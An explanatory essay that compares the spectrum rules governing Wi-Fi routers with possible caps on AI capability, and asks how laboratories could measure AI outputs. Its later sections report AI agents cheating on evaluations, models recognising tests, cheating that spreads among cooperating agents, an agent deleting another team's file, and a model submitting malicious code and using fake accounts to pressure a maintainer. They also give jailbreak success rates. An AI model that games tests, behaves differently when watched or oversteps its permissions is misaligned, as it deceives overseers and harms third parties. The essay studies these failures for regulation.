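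Both sides had valid concerns. Changing a country setting had caused interference with safety equipment, and a router without security updates puts its owner and others at risk. Locking the radio while leaving the rest of the software open addresses most of both concerns, much as a shielded module lets a laptop maker change the rest of the computer. But this costs more than a complete lock, and the FCC's rules gave manufacturers no reason to spend the extra money.

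A later FCC order, *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), adopted in July, proposes to stop companies from promoting a device's ability to operate outside its approved limits. The FCC asked whether such a rule would violate the constitutional right to free speech.

### When a ban on changes blocks repairs

The same order describes how a strict rule on changes nearly stopped security updates for millions of existing devices. In October 2025 the FCC barred changes to "covered" equipment, which the government considers a national security risk. The ban included Class I changes, which normally need no filing. In March 2026 the FCC added foreign-made routers to the covered list, except models with special approval. Without an exception to the ban, manufacturers could not have kept sending security updates to foreign-made routers already in people's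 homes.

The FCC waived the ban for such updates on the day it listed the routers. It had already done the same for foreign-made drones, and both waivers now run until January 2029. In July it proposed to make the exception permanent for all covered equipment already certified, and it amended section 2.1043 to bar changes that would turn an approved device into a covered one. Companies named on the covered list must now obtain a full new certification for any change, even to products that are not themselves covered. In granting the waivers, the FCC recognised that blocking software updates also leaves security flaws unfixed, which may be more dangerous than the changes the ban was meant to prevent.

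### The European provision on software

Article 3(3)(i) of the EU's Radio Equipment Directive is potentially stricter. It requires radio equipment to have features ensuring that software can be loaded only if the combination of equipment and software has been shown to comply. Under Article 4, manufacturers would have to give the authorities information about the combinations they intend to allow.

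Article 3(3)(i) applies only to categories of equipment that the European Commission names in a further legal act. By 2025 the Commission had studied naming some but had not done so, so the provision imposed no duty on router manufacturers. The Free Software Foundation Europe has campaigned against activating it, for much the same reasons EFF gave in the American dispute. If the Commission applied it to routers, independent developers might have to demonstrate compliance for each model their software supports, which few volunteers could afford.

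European law still restricts some software changes. The harmonised standard for 5 GHz Wi-Fi, EN 301 893, requires manufacturers to prevent users from accessing any setting that would defeat radar avoidance. This requirement is narrower than Article 3(3)(i) because it protects only one function.

### Limits that a database can change

Some newer devices must query a database to find out which frequencies they may use and at what power. At 6 GHz, the main users to protect are fixed microwave links, whose locations and frequencies the FCC has on record. A "standard power" access point sends its location to an automated frequency coordination system, which calculates where the device could interfere with a link and returns a list of available frequencies. These access points operate in the bands from 5.925 to 6.425 GHz and from 6.525 to 6.875 GHz (eCFR, *§ 15.403 Definitions*).

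The certified maximum still applies. The FCC's *47 C.F.R. § 15.407* limits the access point to an EIRP of 36 dBm (4 watts) in total and 23 dBm (200 milliwatts) in any megahertz. A 20 MHz channel reaches both limits at once. The database may allow less power, or none, near a microwave link. The access point must check the database at least once a day, and if it loses contact it must stop transmitting by the end of the following day. IB-Lenhardt's *FCC §15.407* notes that only some classes of 6 GHz device need the database. Others, such as low-power indoor access points, rely on fixed limits.

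The Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS), at 3.55 to 3.7 GHz, has to react faster because it shares frequencies with navy radars on moving ships. Federal users come first, then companies that bought priority licences, then everyone else. Sensors along the coast detect the radars and alert the databases, which send base stations in the area a command to change frequency or stop transmitting. Under Part 96 of the FCC's rules, a base station must comply within 60 seconds. A manufacturer's faulty update can't impair these sensors because they are separate from the base stations, whereas the 5 GHz rules rely on each access point to detect radar itself.

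A database can also manage the combined interference from many transmitters. *From Spectrum Regulation to Computational Enforcement* (Navaneetha Krishnan and Harinisri, 2026) simulates a system that suspends the strongest contributors whenever total interference at a protected receiver is too high. In crowded conditions, the system protected the receivers in every trial and granted about 89% of the requested access. These percentages are weak evidence about real networks because the simulation used simplified radio paths and invented thresholds. The method would be impossible with ordinary routers that no central system can reach.

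If a microwave operator builds a new link, or the FCC finds that its limits were too generous, the database can send lower limits to devices already in use, so no one has to recall the devices or wait for owners to replace them. But users then depend on the database, and an outage or an error in its records could shut down equipment that was causing no harm. The system also relies on each device to report its location correctly and follow its instructions. An operator who could load software that ignores those instructions would bypass the database as easily as others bypassed radar avoidance, so the FCC still has to make manufacturers secure the software that controls the radio.

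## What could be capped in an AI system in place of output power?

A database can send a 6 GHz router a lower power limit because both express power in watts. AI systems have no equivalent unit. A legal cap would need a quantity that testers can measure and that rises with the risk of harm. It should also be hard for a developer to meet the cap without reducing the risk.

Current laws avoid the problem by counting the computation used to train a model. On the output side, there are at least five candidates for a cap.

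| Quantity | Possible unit | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability on set tasks | Length of task completed, in hours of human work | Run the system on tasks that people have also done |
| Volume or speed of work | Tokens per day, copies running at once, or operations per second | Read the meters in the data centre |
| Prohibited outputs | Failures per 100,000 requests | Grade the answers to a sample of requests |
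| Permissions and tools | A list of allowed actions, some with amounts such as dollars per day | Inspect the settings and attempt forbidden actions |
| Effects in the world | Money lost, people hurt, or the factor by which work speeds up | Collect incident reports or run controlled trials |

A token is a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes.

### Training computation, the quantity in current law

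The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, each an addition or multiplication. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither law caps computation, since a developer may exceed the threshold if it takes on more duties.

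A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training data. A model with 500 billion adjustable values, trained on 10 trillion tokens, needs about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the European threshold and under the Californian one. Developers know this figure before training starts, and a threshold based on it spares small companies because large training runs are expensive. For years, more computation had also fairly reliably produced more capable models.

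That last relationship has weakened, as Ball and Ramakrishnan explain in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). Supporters of SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that also set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, wanted it to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Such models often do better when they use more computation on each question, which a count of training computation doesn't include.

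How to count training computation is also open to dispute. The total may or may not include computation used to produce artificial training data or used in failed training runs. If a covered model designs a more efficient successor, lawmakers have to decide whether the successor is covered too. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect developers to exploit such questions to stay just under the threshold. SB 53 settles part of the dispute by counting later fine-tuning. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies by a measure such as annual spending on AI research, which is another input, but they concede that nobody has found a better property of models to use as a trigger. Training computation is a tolerable basis for choosing which models to test, though capping it is a poor way to limit what they can do.

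### Ability, in hours of human work

The nearest thing to a unit of ability comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. The length is the time a human expert needs, and the model itself is typically several times faster. METR runs each model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve that can be written as:

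p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the time horizon, and k measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 40 hours and k is 1, the model completes 80% of 10-hour tasks and 20% of 160-hour tasks. A cap on the horizon would therefore make success at longer tasks less likely but not impossible.

METR added much longer tasks in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), and the time horizon of the best models doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year and a hundredfold in two. The FCC's one-watt limit for spread spectrum dates from 1985, but a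 cap on the time horizon that took two years to negotiate would probably be out of date by the time it took effect.

Horizon estimates are uncertain, especially for the strongest models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is about 12 times the bottom. ETSI once allowed an uncertainty of ±6 dB for radiated emissions, which spans a factor of 16, so the interval's width alone would not disqualify the measure.

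A bigger problem is that a tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans can add much more difficulty at one point on the scale than at another, whereas ten decibels is a tenfold increase in power at any level. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian 2026) re-analyses 228 tasks and 26 models and finds that difficulty for AI hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

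The human times are also uncertain. In the version of the test released in January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of 31 long tasks, and most of those in the November update are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), calculates that a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. In March, METR (2026) also corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' values by as much as a quarter. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single model's value, which is what a cap would have to use.

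Scores on set tasks are also a poor guide to performance on messier work. In one of METR's new tests, models design an evaluation for METR's own researchers. The staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office, and none of them, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities, met its standard for employees (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) finds that time horizons at 80% success extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times longer than those estimated from real work inside OpenAI and 41 times longer than those from inside Google.

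Models do best on tasks that a computer can check, and a computer can often check whether an attack on software has worked. A regulator should therefore be more cautious than an employer might be about concluding that the scores overstate what models can do.

A developer could meet an ability cap by training a model to fail on tasks like those in the test, or by submitting it with poor tools and a small computing budget. The horizon combines results from several subjects, so the developer could also sell a system that is mediocre on average but excellent at cyberattacks.

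### Thresholds in company policies

Some AI companies have written their own capability thresholds, which describe a dangerous ability in words and set out precautions for models that have it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

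The higher threshold concerns novel weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in advance.

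Anthropic's threshold for AI research is met if either its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that automation plausibly explains. A doubled pace means two years' progress in one, so if better algorithms and more computation normally gave a ninefold gain in a year, the doubled pace would give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

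These thresholds describe the feared harm far more directly than hours of human work do, but "significantly help" has no unit. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It also sets the thresholds and judges its own models against them. According to Anthropic's web page listing the policy's versions, the company changed the definition for novel weapons in May 2026 to match the danger better. A developer under commercial pressure could use the same freedom to raise a threshold so that its models don't cross it.

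The thresholds in Anthropic's policy are not caps either. A model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards, but Anthropic may still release it. Part 15 treats garage-door openers similarly, letting them exceed the general limit if they stop transmitting within seconds. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI, Anthropic's policy now separates precautions the company promises to take whatever its competitors do from stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry.

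### Two restricted releases

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of a leap in its hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found, from public evidence, a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

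The time horizon would have been little help in this decision. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart that May, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public on 9 June. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to the announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The April restriction limited who could use the ability, much as a licence does for a powerful radio station, while the June safeguards limited which requests could reach it, as a filter would.

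Unlike a radio filter, a safeguard that diverts questions about software flaws will turn away some legitimate users. Someone with bad intentions may get past it by rewording a request or splitting it into parts that look harmless.

### Volume and speed

Of the five quantities, volume is the easiest to measure, since data centres already count tokens and computation for billing, but it is only loosely related to harm. Millions of tokens of homework help are less dangerous than one page of accurate instructions for making a nerve agent. Volume matters more when the harm comes from repetition, as with fraudulent messages or automated searches for vulnerable computers.

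Limiting the computation a system can use per question would also restrain its ability, because models like o1 do better with more time to think. But it would restrain ability on difficult legitimate questions too. Computation is also an input, so this is an output-side limit only in a loose sense.

The European formula for medium utilisation multiplies a radio's power by its transmission time. An AI rule could similarly combine a model's capability with the number of copies running, letting weak models run freely and restricting the number of copies of a strong one. The radio product is average power, a physical quantity, but nobody knows whether one copy of a model with a 40-hour time horizon is as dangerous as forty copies of a model with a 1-hour horizon. If a task can't be divided, weaker models may be unable to complete it however many copies are run.

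Developers could comply with a cap on tokens by getting more work out of each token or by splitting a customer's use among several accounts. A model that people run on their own computers has no central meter.

### The rate of prohibited outputs

Suppose a system gives a prohibited answer once in every 100,000 requests. If people send it a billion requests, the number of failures is:

1,000,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10,000

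If use grows to ten billion requests, the same failure rate of one in 100,000 produces 100,000 failures. To hold the total at 10,000, the developer would have to cut the rate to one in a million. Emission limits on single devices have the same weakness, since total emissions can rise as more devices are used.

An average over ordinary users is also a poor guide to the risk from people who are trying to cause a failure. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, a person who makes 100,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. After 300,000 attempts, the chance is 95%. Software can make that many attempts. The real chance is likely to be higher because a skilled attacker learns from each refusal.

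The total number of failures is a poor measure of harm. Adding up the power of unrelated transmitters makes sense because a microwatt of noise does about the same damage whichever device it comes from. But AI failures range from an insult to usable help with a weapon, and no number of insults does as much harm as that help.

Suppose 9,999 of the 10,000 failures cost $10 each and the last one costs $1 billion. If the developer prevents 9,000 of the $10 failures, the number of failures falls by 90%, but the total damage falls by less than 0.01%.

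A separate limit for each type of failure, like the separate limits radio rules set for each range of frequencies, would be better than a single cap on expected harm. A regulator could calculate expected harm as N(p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + …), where N is the number of requests, p the rate of each type of failure and s its severity. But the severity weights would have to come from political judgement, and the largest would belong to events so rare that there is hardly any data on them.

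A rate is also easy to dilute. A developer with 10 failures in a million requests can add nine million trivial requests, perhaps from an automatic spell checker, and report one failure per million, even though the same 10 failures still happen. The developer could also define the prohibited category narrowly, or train the model to refuse the test questions and little else.

### Permissions and tools

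An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by using software, can do only what its tools and accounts allow. For example, an agent that can read a company's files but can't send anything outside the company can't email those files to a stranger. Such limits may be yes-or-no or may be set in natural units, such as the dollars an agent can spend in a day before a person has to approve more. A tester can check a spending limit by attempting a forbidden payment and seeing whether it goes through.

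One threshold in Anthropic's policy already depends on access. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can act independently enough to plausibly carry out catastrophic sabotage. The same model may therefore be above it inside an AI company and below it in a homework app. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues 2026) makes the more general point that risk comes from digital systems, computing hardware and governance together, and that a model can cause harm even if its developer never offers it to the public.

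Permissions closely reflect the harm a system could do through its own actions, but they are almost useless as a limit on harmful advice, because a person who has read how to make a poison needs nothing further from the model. Permission to run code or use a web browser may also cover thousands of actions that nobody listed. A developer could get a system certified with few tools and leave customers to connect the rest, much as internet providers fitted larger antennas than the FCC had approved.

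### Effects in the world

Measuring harm directly would remove the need for a proxy, though the harm usually has to happen first. But researchers can measure some effects beforehand in an experiment. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This measure has a clear unit, but it covers one task and is relative to another model. A similar trial for biological weapons would have to use harmless substitutes, and its result would depend on how well they matched the real work.

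It is difficult to tell what caused an effect without an experiment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates from the company's internal data that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own threshold is a doubling, which falls within that interval, so the measurement could not show whether the company had crossed it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

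A company could stay under a cap on measured effects by keeping fewer records or attributing incidents to its customers. Such a cap would also act only after harm had occurred, like the FCC's power to shut down a device that causes harmful interference. Acting afterward is acceptable for a disrupted weather radar, which recovers when the transmitter stops, but not for an epidemic.

### Intended ability and prohibited behaviour

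In an AI system, the useful ability a developer sells corresponds to a transmitter's in-band power, and behaviour the developer is supposed to prevent corresponds to unwanted emissions. A router's main signal and its harmonic can both be measured in watts, but an AI system's ability and misbehaviour have no common unit.

Prohibited behaviour is better defined than ability, provided the rule names particular acts. Whether an agent deleted files it had no permission to touch is usually a question of fact, and customers lose nothing when a developer prevents such deletions. Measured ability depends on which tasks the testers choose and how hard they try to draw out the model's best performance, and a cap on it removes useful abilities along with dangerous ones.

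The distinction fails when an answer, such as a description of a software flaw, is useful or dangerous depending on who uses it, because a grader who sees only the answer can't tell who that will be. Anthropic dealt with this for Mythos Preview by choosing who could use the model.

A more capable AI system can do more damage each time it fails, so the permitted rate of prohibited behaviour should fall as ability rises. The FCC's relative limit would be the wrong precedent because it lets a stronger transmitter emit more outside its band. For the worst outputs, a fixed limit like those in the restricted bands would make more sense, applied to every system regardless of ability.

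Limits on behaviour also leave the model's underlying ability in place. Someone who steals a model, or downloads one its developer has released, may be able to remove its refusals and use its full abilities. A cap on ability would still hold in that case, so a reliable unit for measuring ability would be valuable, though no current unit is good enough to write into law.

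## Can a laboratory measure an AI system's outputs as it measures a spectrum?

If a law did name a quantity to cap, a laboratory would still have to measure it. Several conditions make this possible for the Wi-Fi router. The laboratory knows the range of frequencies to search, from 9 kHz to about 24.6 GHz. It reports the result in a physical unit, using instruments whose calibration it can trace to national standards. It knows that the router's emissions are strongest at full power with the highest-gain antenna. It can also assume that the router will emit roughly the same in a living room as it did in the chamber. AI testing meets some of these conditions only weakly and does not meet others.

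### A range nobody can scan

A spectrum analyser can cover the router's range without gaps in about 24,600 steps of 1 MHz. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰, possible prompts of just 100 tokens. Most of these are gibberish, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to try, so a tester has to choose a sample.

Testing a sample of prompts may not be enough, because similar prompts often lead to different behaviour. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks with three versions of the instructions. Some models cheated, for example by searching the internet for a published solution. The tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% with the plain instructions to 8.5% with the sternest ones, which warned that cheating meant automatic failure. For four models, though, an anti-cheating prompt increased cheating. A tester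 who used only one version could not have predicted the results of the others.

Another approach is to pay people to look for failures. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public competitions in which participants try to get past models' safeguards. In a November 2026 competition with 24 models, reported in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least resistant. Motivated attackers find failures that no fixed list of prompts contains, but when they stop finding them, nobody knows whether any are left.

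The tester must also decide what an output means. A description of a software flaw may help either a defender or an attacker, and actions can be just as ambiguous. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Gray Swan scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The same command would have been correct for an abandoned file, so a grader has to know the circumstances as well as the command.

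### Instruments without calibration

In AI testing, the measuring instrument is often a person or another model that judges a record of what the tested system did. Different judges can produce very different figures. Kouremetis cites two earlier audits of cheating on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. One found cheating in 0.3% of records, and the other found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. In his own study, 37.1% of successful attempts under the plain instructions involved cheating.

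These figures are not fully comparable because the audits covered different models and the 0.3% is a share of all records. Even so, a hundredfold spread would be alarming in a radio laboratory. The 0.3% came from NIST, the US standards institute that accredits American certifiers of radio equipment. NIST cautions that its figures show what its current tool detected, not definitively how any model behaves.

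Cheating also distorts measurements of ability. The models in Kouremetis's study passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, and cheating inflated some models' results as much as fivefold. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests frontier models, reports cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations. Discarding every cheated pass could understate a model's hacking ability, because some models in Kouremetis's study read the answers from files in the testing system itself, which takes some of the skill that a cap on hacking ability would be meant to limit.

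Researchers have begun to check these instruments. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of detecting cheating on programming tasks: hidden tests, a model acting as judge, and a check for edits to the test files. It also compared them with human review. The model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added little.

Ambiguous cases remain the difficulty. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids them by planting shortcuts in its tasks and using software to detect whether a model takes them. A laboratory could use planted shortcuts much as it uses a signal source of known strength to check an analyser, but they reveal only the kinds of cheating that the test's designers anticipated.

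### The highest-gain antenna

The result of an AI test depends heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, training and effort that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. One example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes these scores from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark.

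The set-ups differ mainly in what the model can remember. In the standard version, it carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted version also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives detailed results for the previous model, which could run with different amounts of reasoning:

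| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

A radio laboratory can pick the worst-case antenna from data sheets, because more gain always means a stronger signal. GPT-6 Astra has no setting that works this way. In the standard set-up, it did worse with a little reasoning than with none, and in the adapted set-up, it scored best at high reasoning effort rather than maximum. A tester who turned everything up would have come close to the highest score in this case, but only after choosing the right set-up.

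OpenAI had a similar experience with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how staff were puzzled by the model's low scores and found that two settings tripled them. The official score was 7.8% because the test software discarded the model's reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the surrounding software as well as the model. ARC Prize answered that a fair comparison needs the same set-up for everyone.

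Both have a point, and the choice of set-up can change which model comes first. On the leaderboard in ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2 has 100% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has 97.72%. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard set-up, almost nine points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

A legal cap on ability should apply to the highest level that a determined user could reach, just as radio transmitters are tested with the highest-gain antenna. But the FCC also restricts which antennas will fit, whereas AI users can connect a model to almost any tool, including tools that appear after the test. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run its own code, the model wrote maze solvers and small software libraries for individual games. A high score proves that a system can do the tasks, but a low one may only mean that the tester missed a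 better set-up, so testing gives a lower bound on ability when a cap requires an upper bound.

### Scales that run out

A test scored from 0 to 100% has a maximum, unlike a decibel scale. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to separate strong models, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the score to 98%. The next model can gain only about two points, however much better it is.

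A saturated test can make very different systems look the same. Ten entries on ARC Prize's leaderboard share a score of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest of its three benchmarks. One of the ten, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, scores 35% on ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6.2 scores 100%. A law that capped ability by ARC-AGI-1 score would have treated the two systems as equals.

Testers usually replace a saturated test with a harder one, but a harder test can saturate quickly too. ARC-AGI-3 was meant to be hard, and OpenAI's models went from 7.78% in July to 99.95% in September, although some of the gain came from the change of set-up. A new test also has a new scale, so its scores can't be compared with the old ones unless testers run some of the same models on both. Saturation matters less in tests for prohibited behaviour, where the best result is zero failures and the difficulty is showing that failures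 are as rare as the test suggests.

### Systems that recognise a test

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test. The software detected the test partly from the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car runs on rollers in a laboratory. The pollution controls worked fully during a test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the difference by driving the cars with portable instruments on board.

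AI models can also often recognise a test (evaluation awareness). *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that the leading models of the time could tell tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. By 2026 Anthropic was reporting that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of the transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the rate rose sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with high autonomy. A regulator would most want to see natural behaviour in those scenarios.

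Volkswagen engineers wrote software that detected when a car was being tested. An AI model can learn to recognise tests without its developer intending it, because tests tend to contain tidy problems, invented names and unusually convenient opportunities to misbehave. An inspector may find the deceptive code in a diesel car's software, but a model has no corresponding line of code.

Evaluation awareness can distort results in either direction. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use, or worse if it decides that the people in the scenario are fictional and nothing it does matters. The second possibility became important after a cybersecurity test in July 2026, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no harm resulted.

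*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which AISI published in October, replayed the situation in simulations and found that the model frequently concluded, for reasons that did not hold up, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar behaviour. The report therefore advises evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions that the situation is simulated. This is sensible, since a model that wrongly dismisses real people as fictional in a test could do the same in real use.

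Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models did better in the replayed scenario, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether training improved them or they recognised the test. A laboratory that measured only the rate of attacks could not distinguish these explanations.

Testers can make the test more like real use, as the researchers in West Virginia did by testing on the road. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a simulated coding job inside an AI company that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. To check this, AISI summarised tasks that its own staff had given a coding agent and ran them through the simulation, which let it separate signs of testing in the task from those in the surroundings. The result holds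 for those models and that kind of job, and a later model may notice signs that these missed. AISI still cites evaluation awareness and limited coverage as reasons for caution about its results.

### How many trials are enough?

Even with a perfectly realistic test, rare failures take a very large number of trials to rule out. Suppose that each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trials in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, the tester needs enough trials that a system failing at rate p would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

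(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p. So:

n ≥ 3/p

By the statistical rule of three, a laboratory needs about 300,000 trials without a failure to show that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. If one trial fails, the laboratory needs about 474,000 trials in total, with no second failure.

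Running 300,000 trials is practical for short questions that software can grade. If an agent takes an hour over each task, the trials would take one copy 34 years, or 400 copies about a month. The laboratory would have to repeat them all whenever an update might have changed the system's behaviour. Testing the router does not require so many trials, because its second harmonic appears every time it transmits at full power.

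The calculation also assumes that the trials represent real use, which is usually its weakest assumption. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous. A random sample of 300,000 requests would then contain about 30 dangerous ones. If the system handles all 30 correctly, the rule of three shows only that it fails on fewer than 10% of such requests. The laboratory could include many more dangerous requests, but it would then need to know how common they are in real use to state an overall failure rate.

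Test results also depend on how difficult the tasks are. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 frontier models multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Simple changes that closed off shortcuts cut the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative fall of 87.7%, which implies a drop from about 6.5% to 0.8%. But the paper also reports that models with almost no cheating on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions, which a laboratory would have missed however many standard trials it ran.

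Failures are not always independent either. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with over 20,000 agents that could see each other's work. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A certificate based on tests of single agents would be weak evidence of how a team of them behaves, and many customers now use teams.

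### What a comparison can show

In December 2026 Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Faisal reports rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, between 8.0% and 19.5% for Google's Gemini 4 models, and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7.

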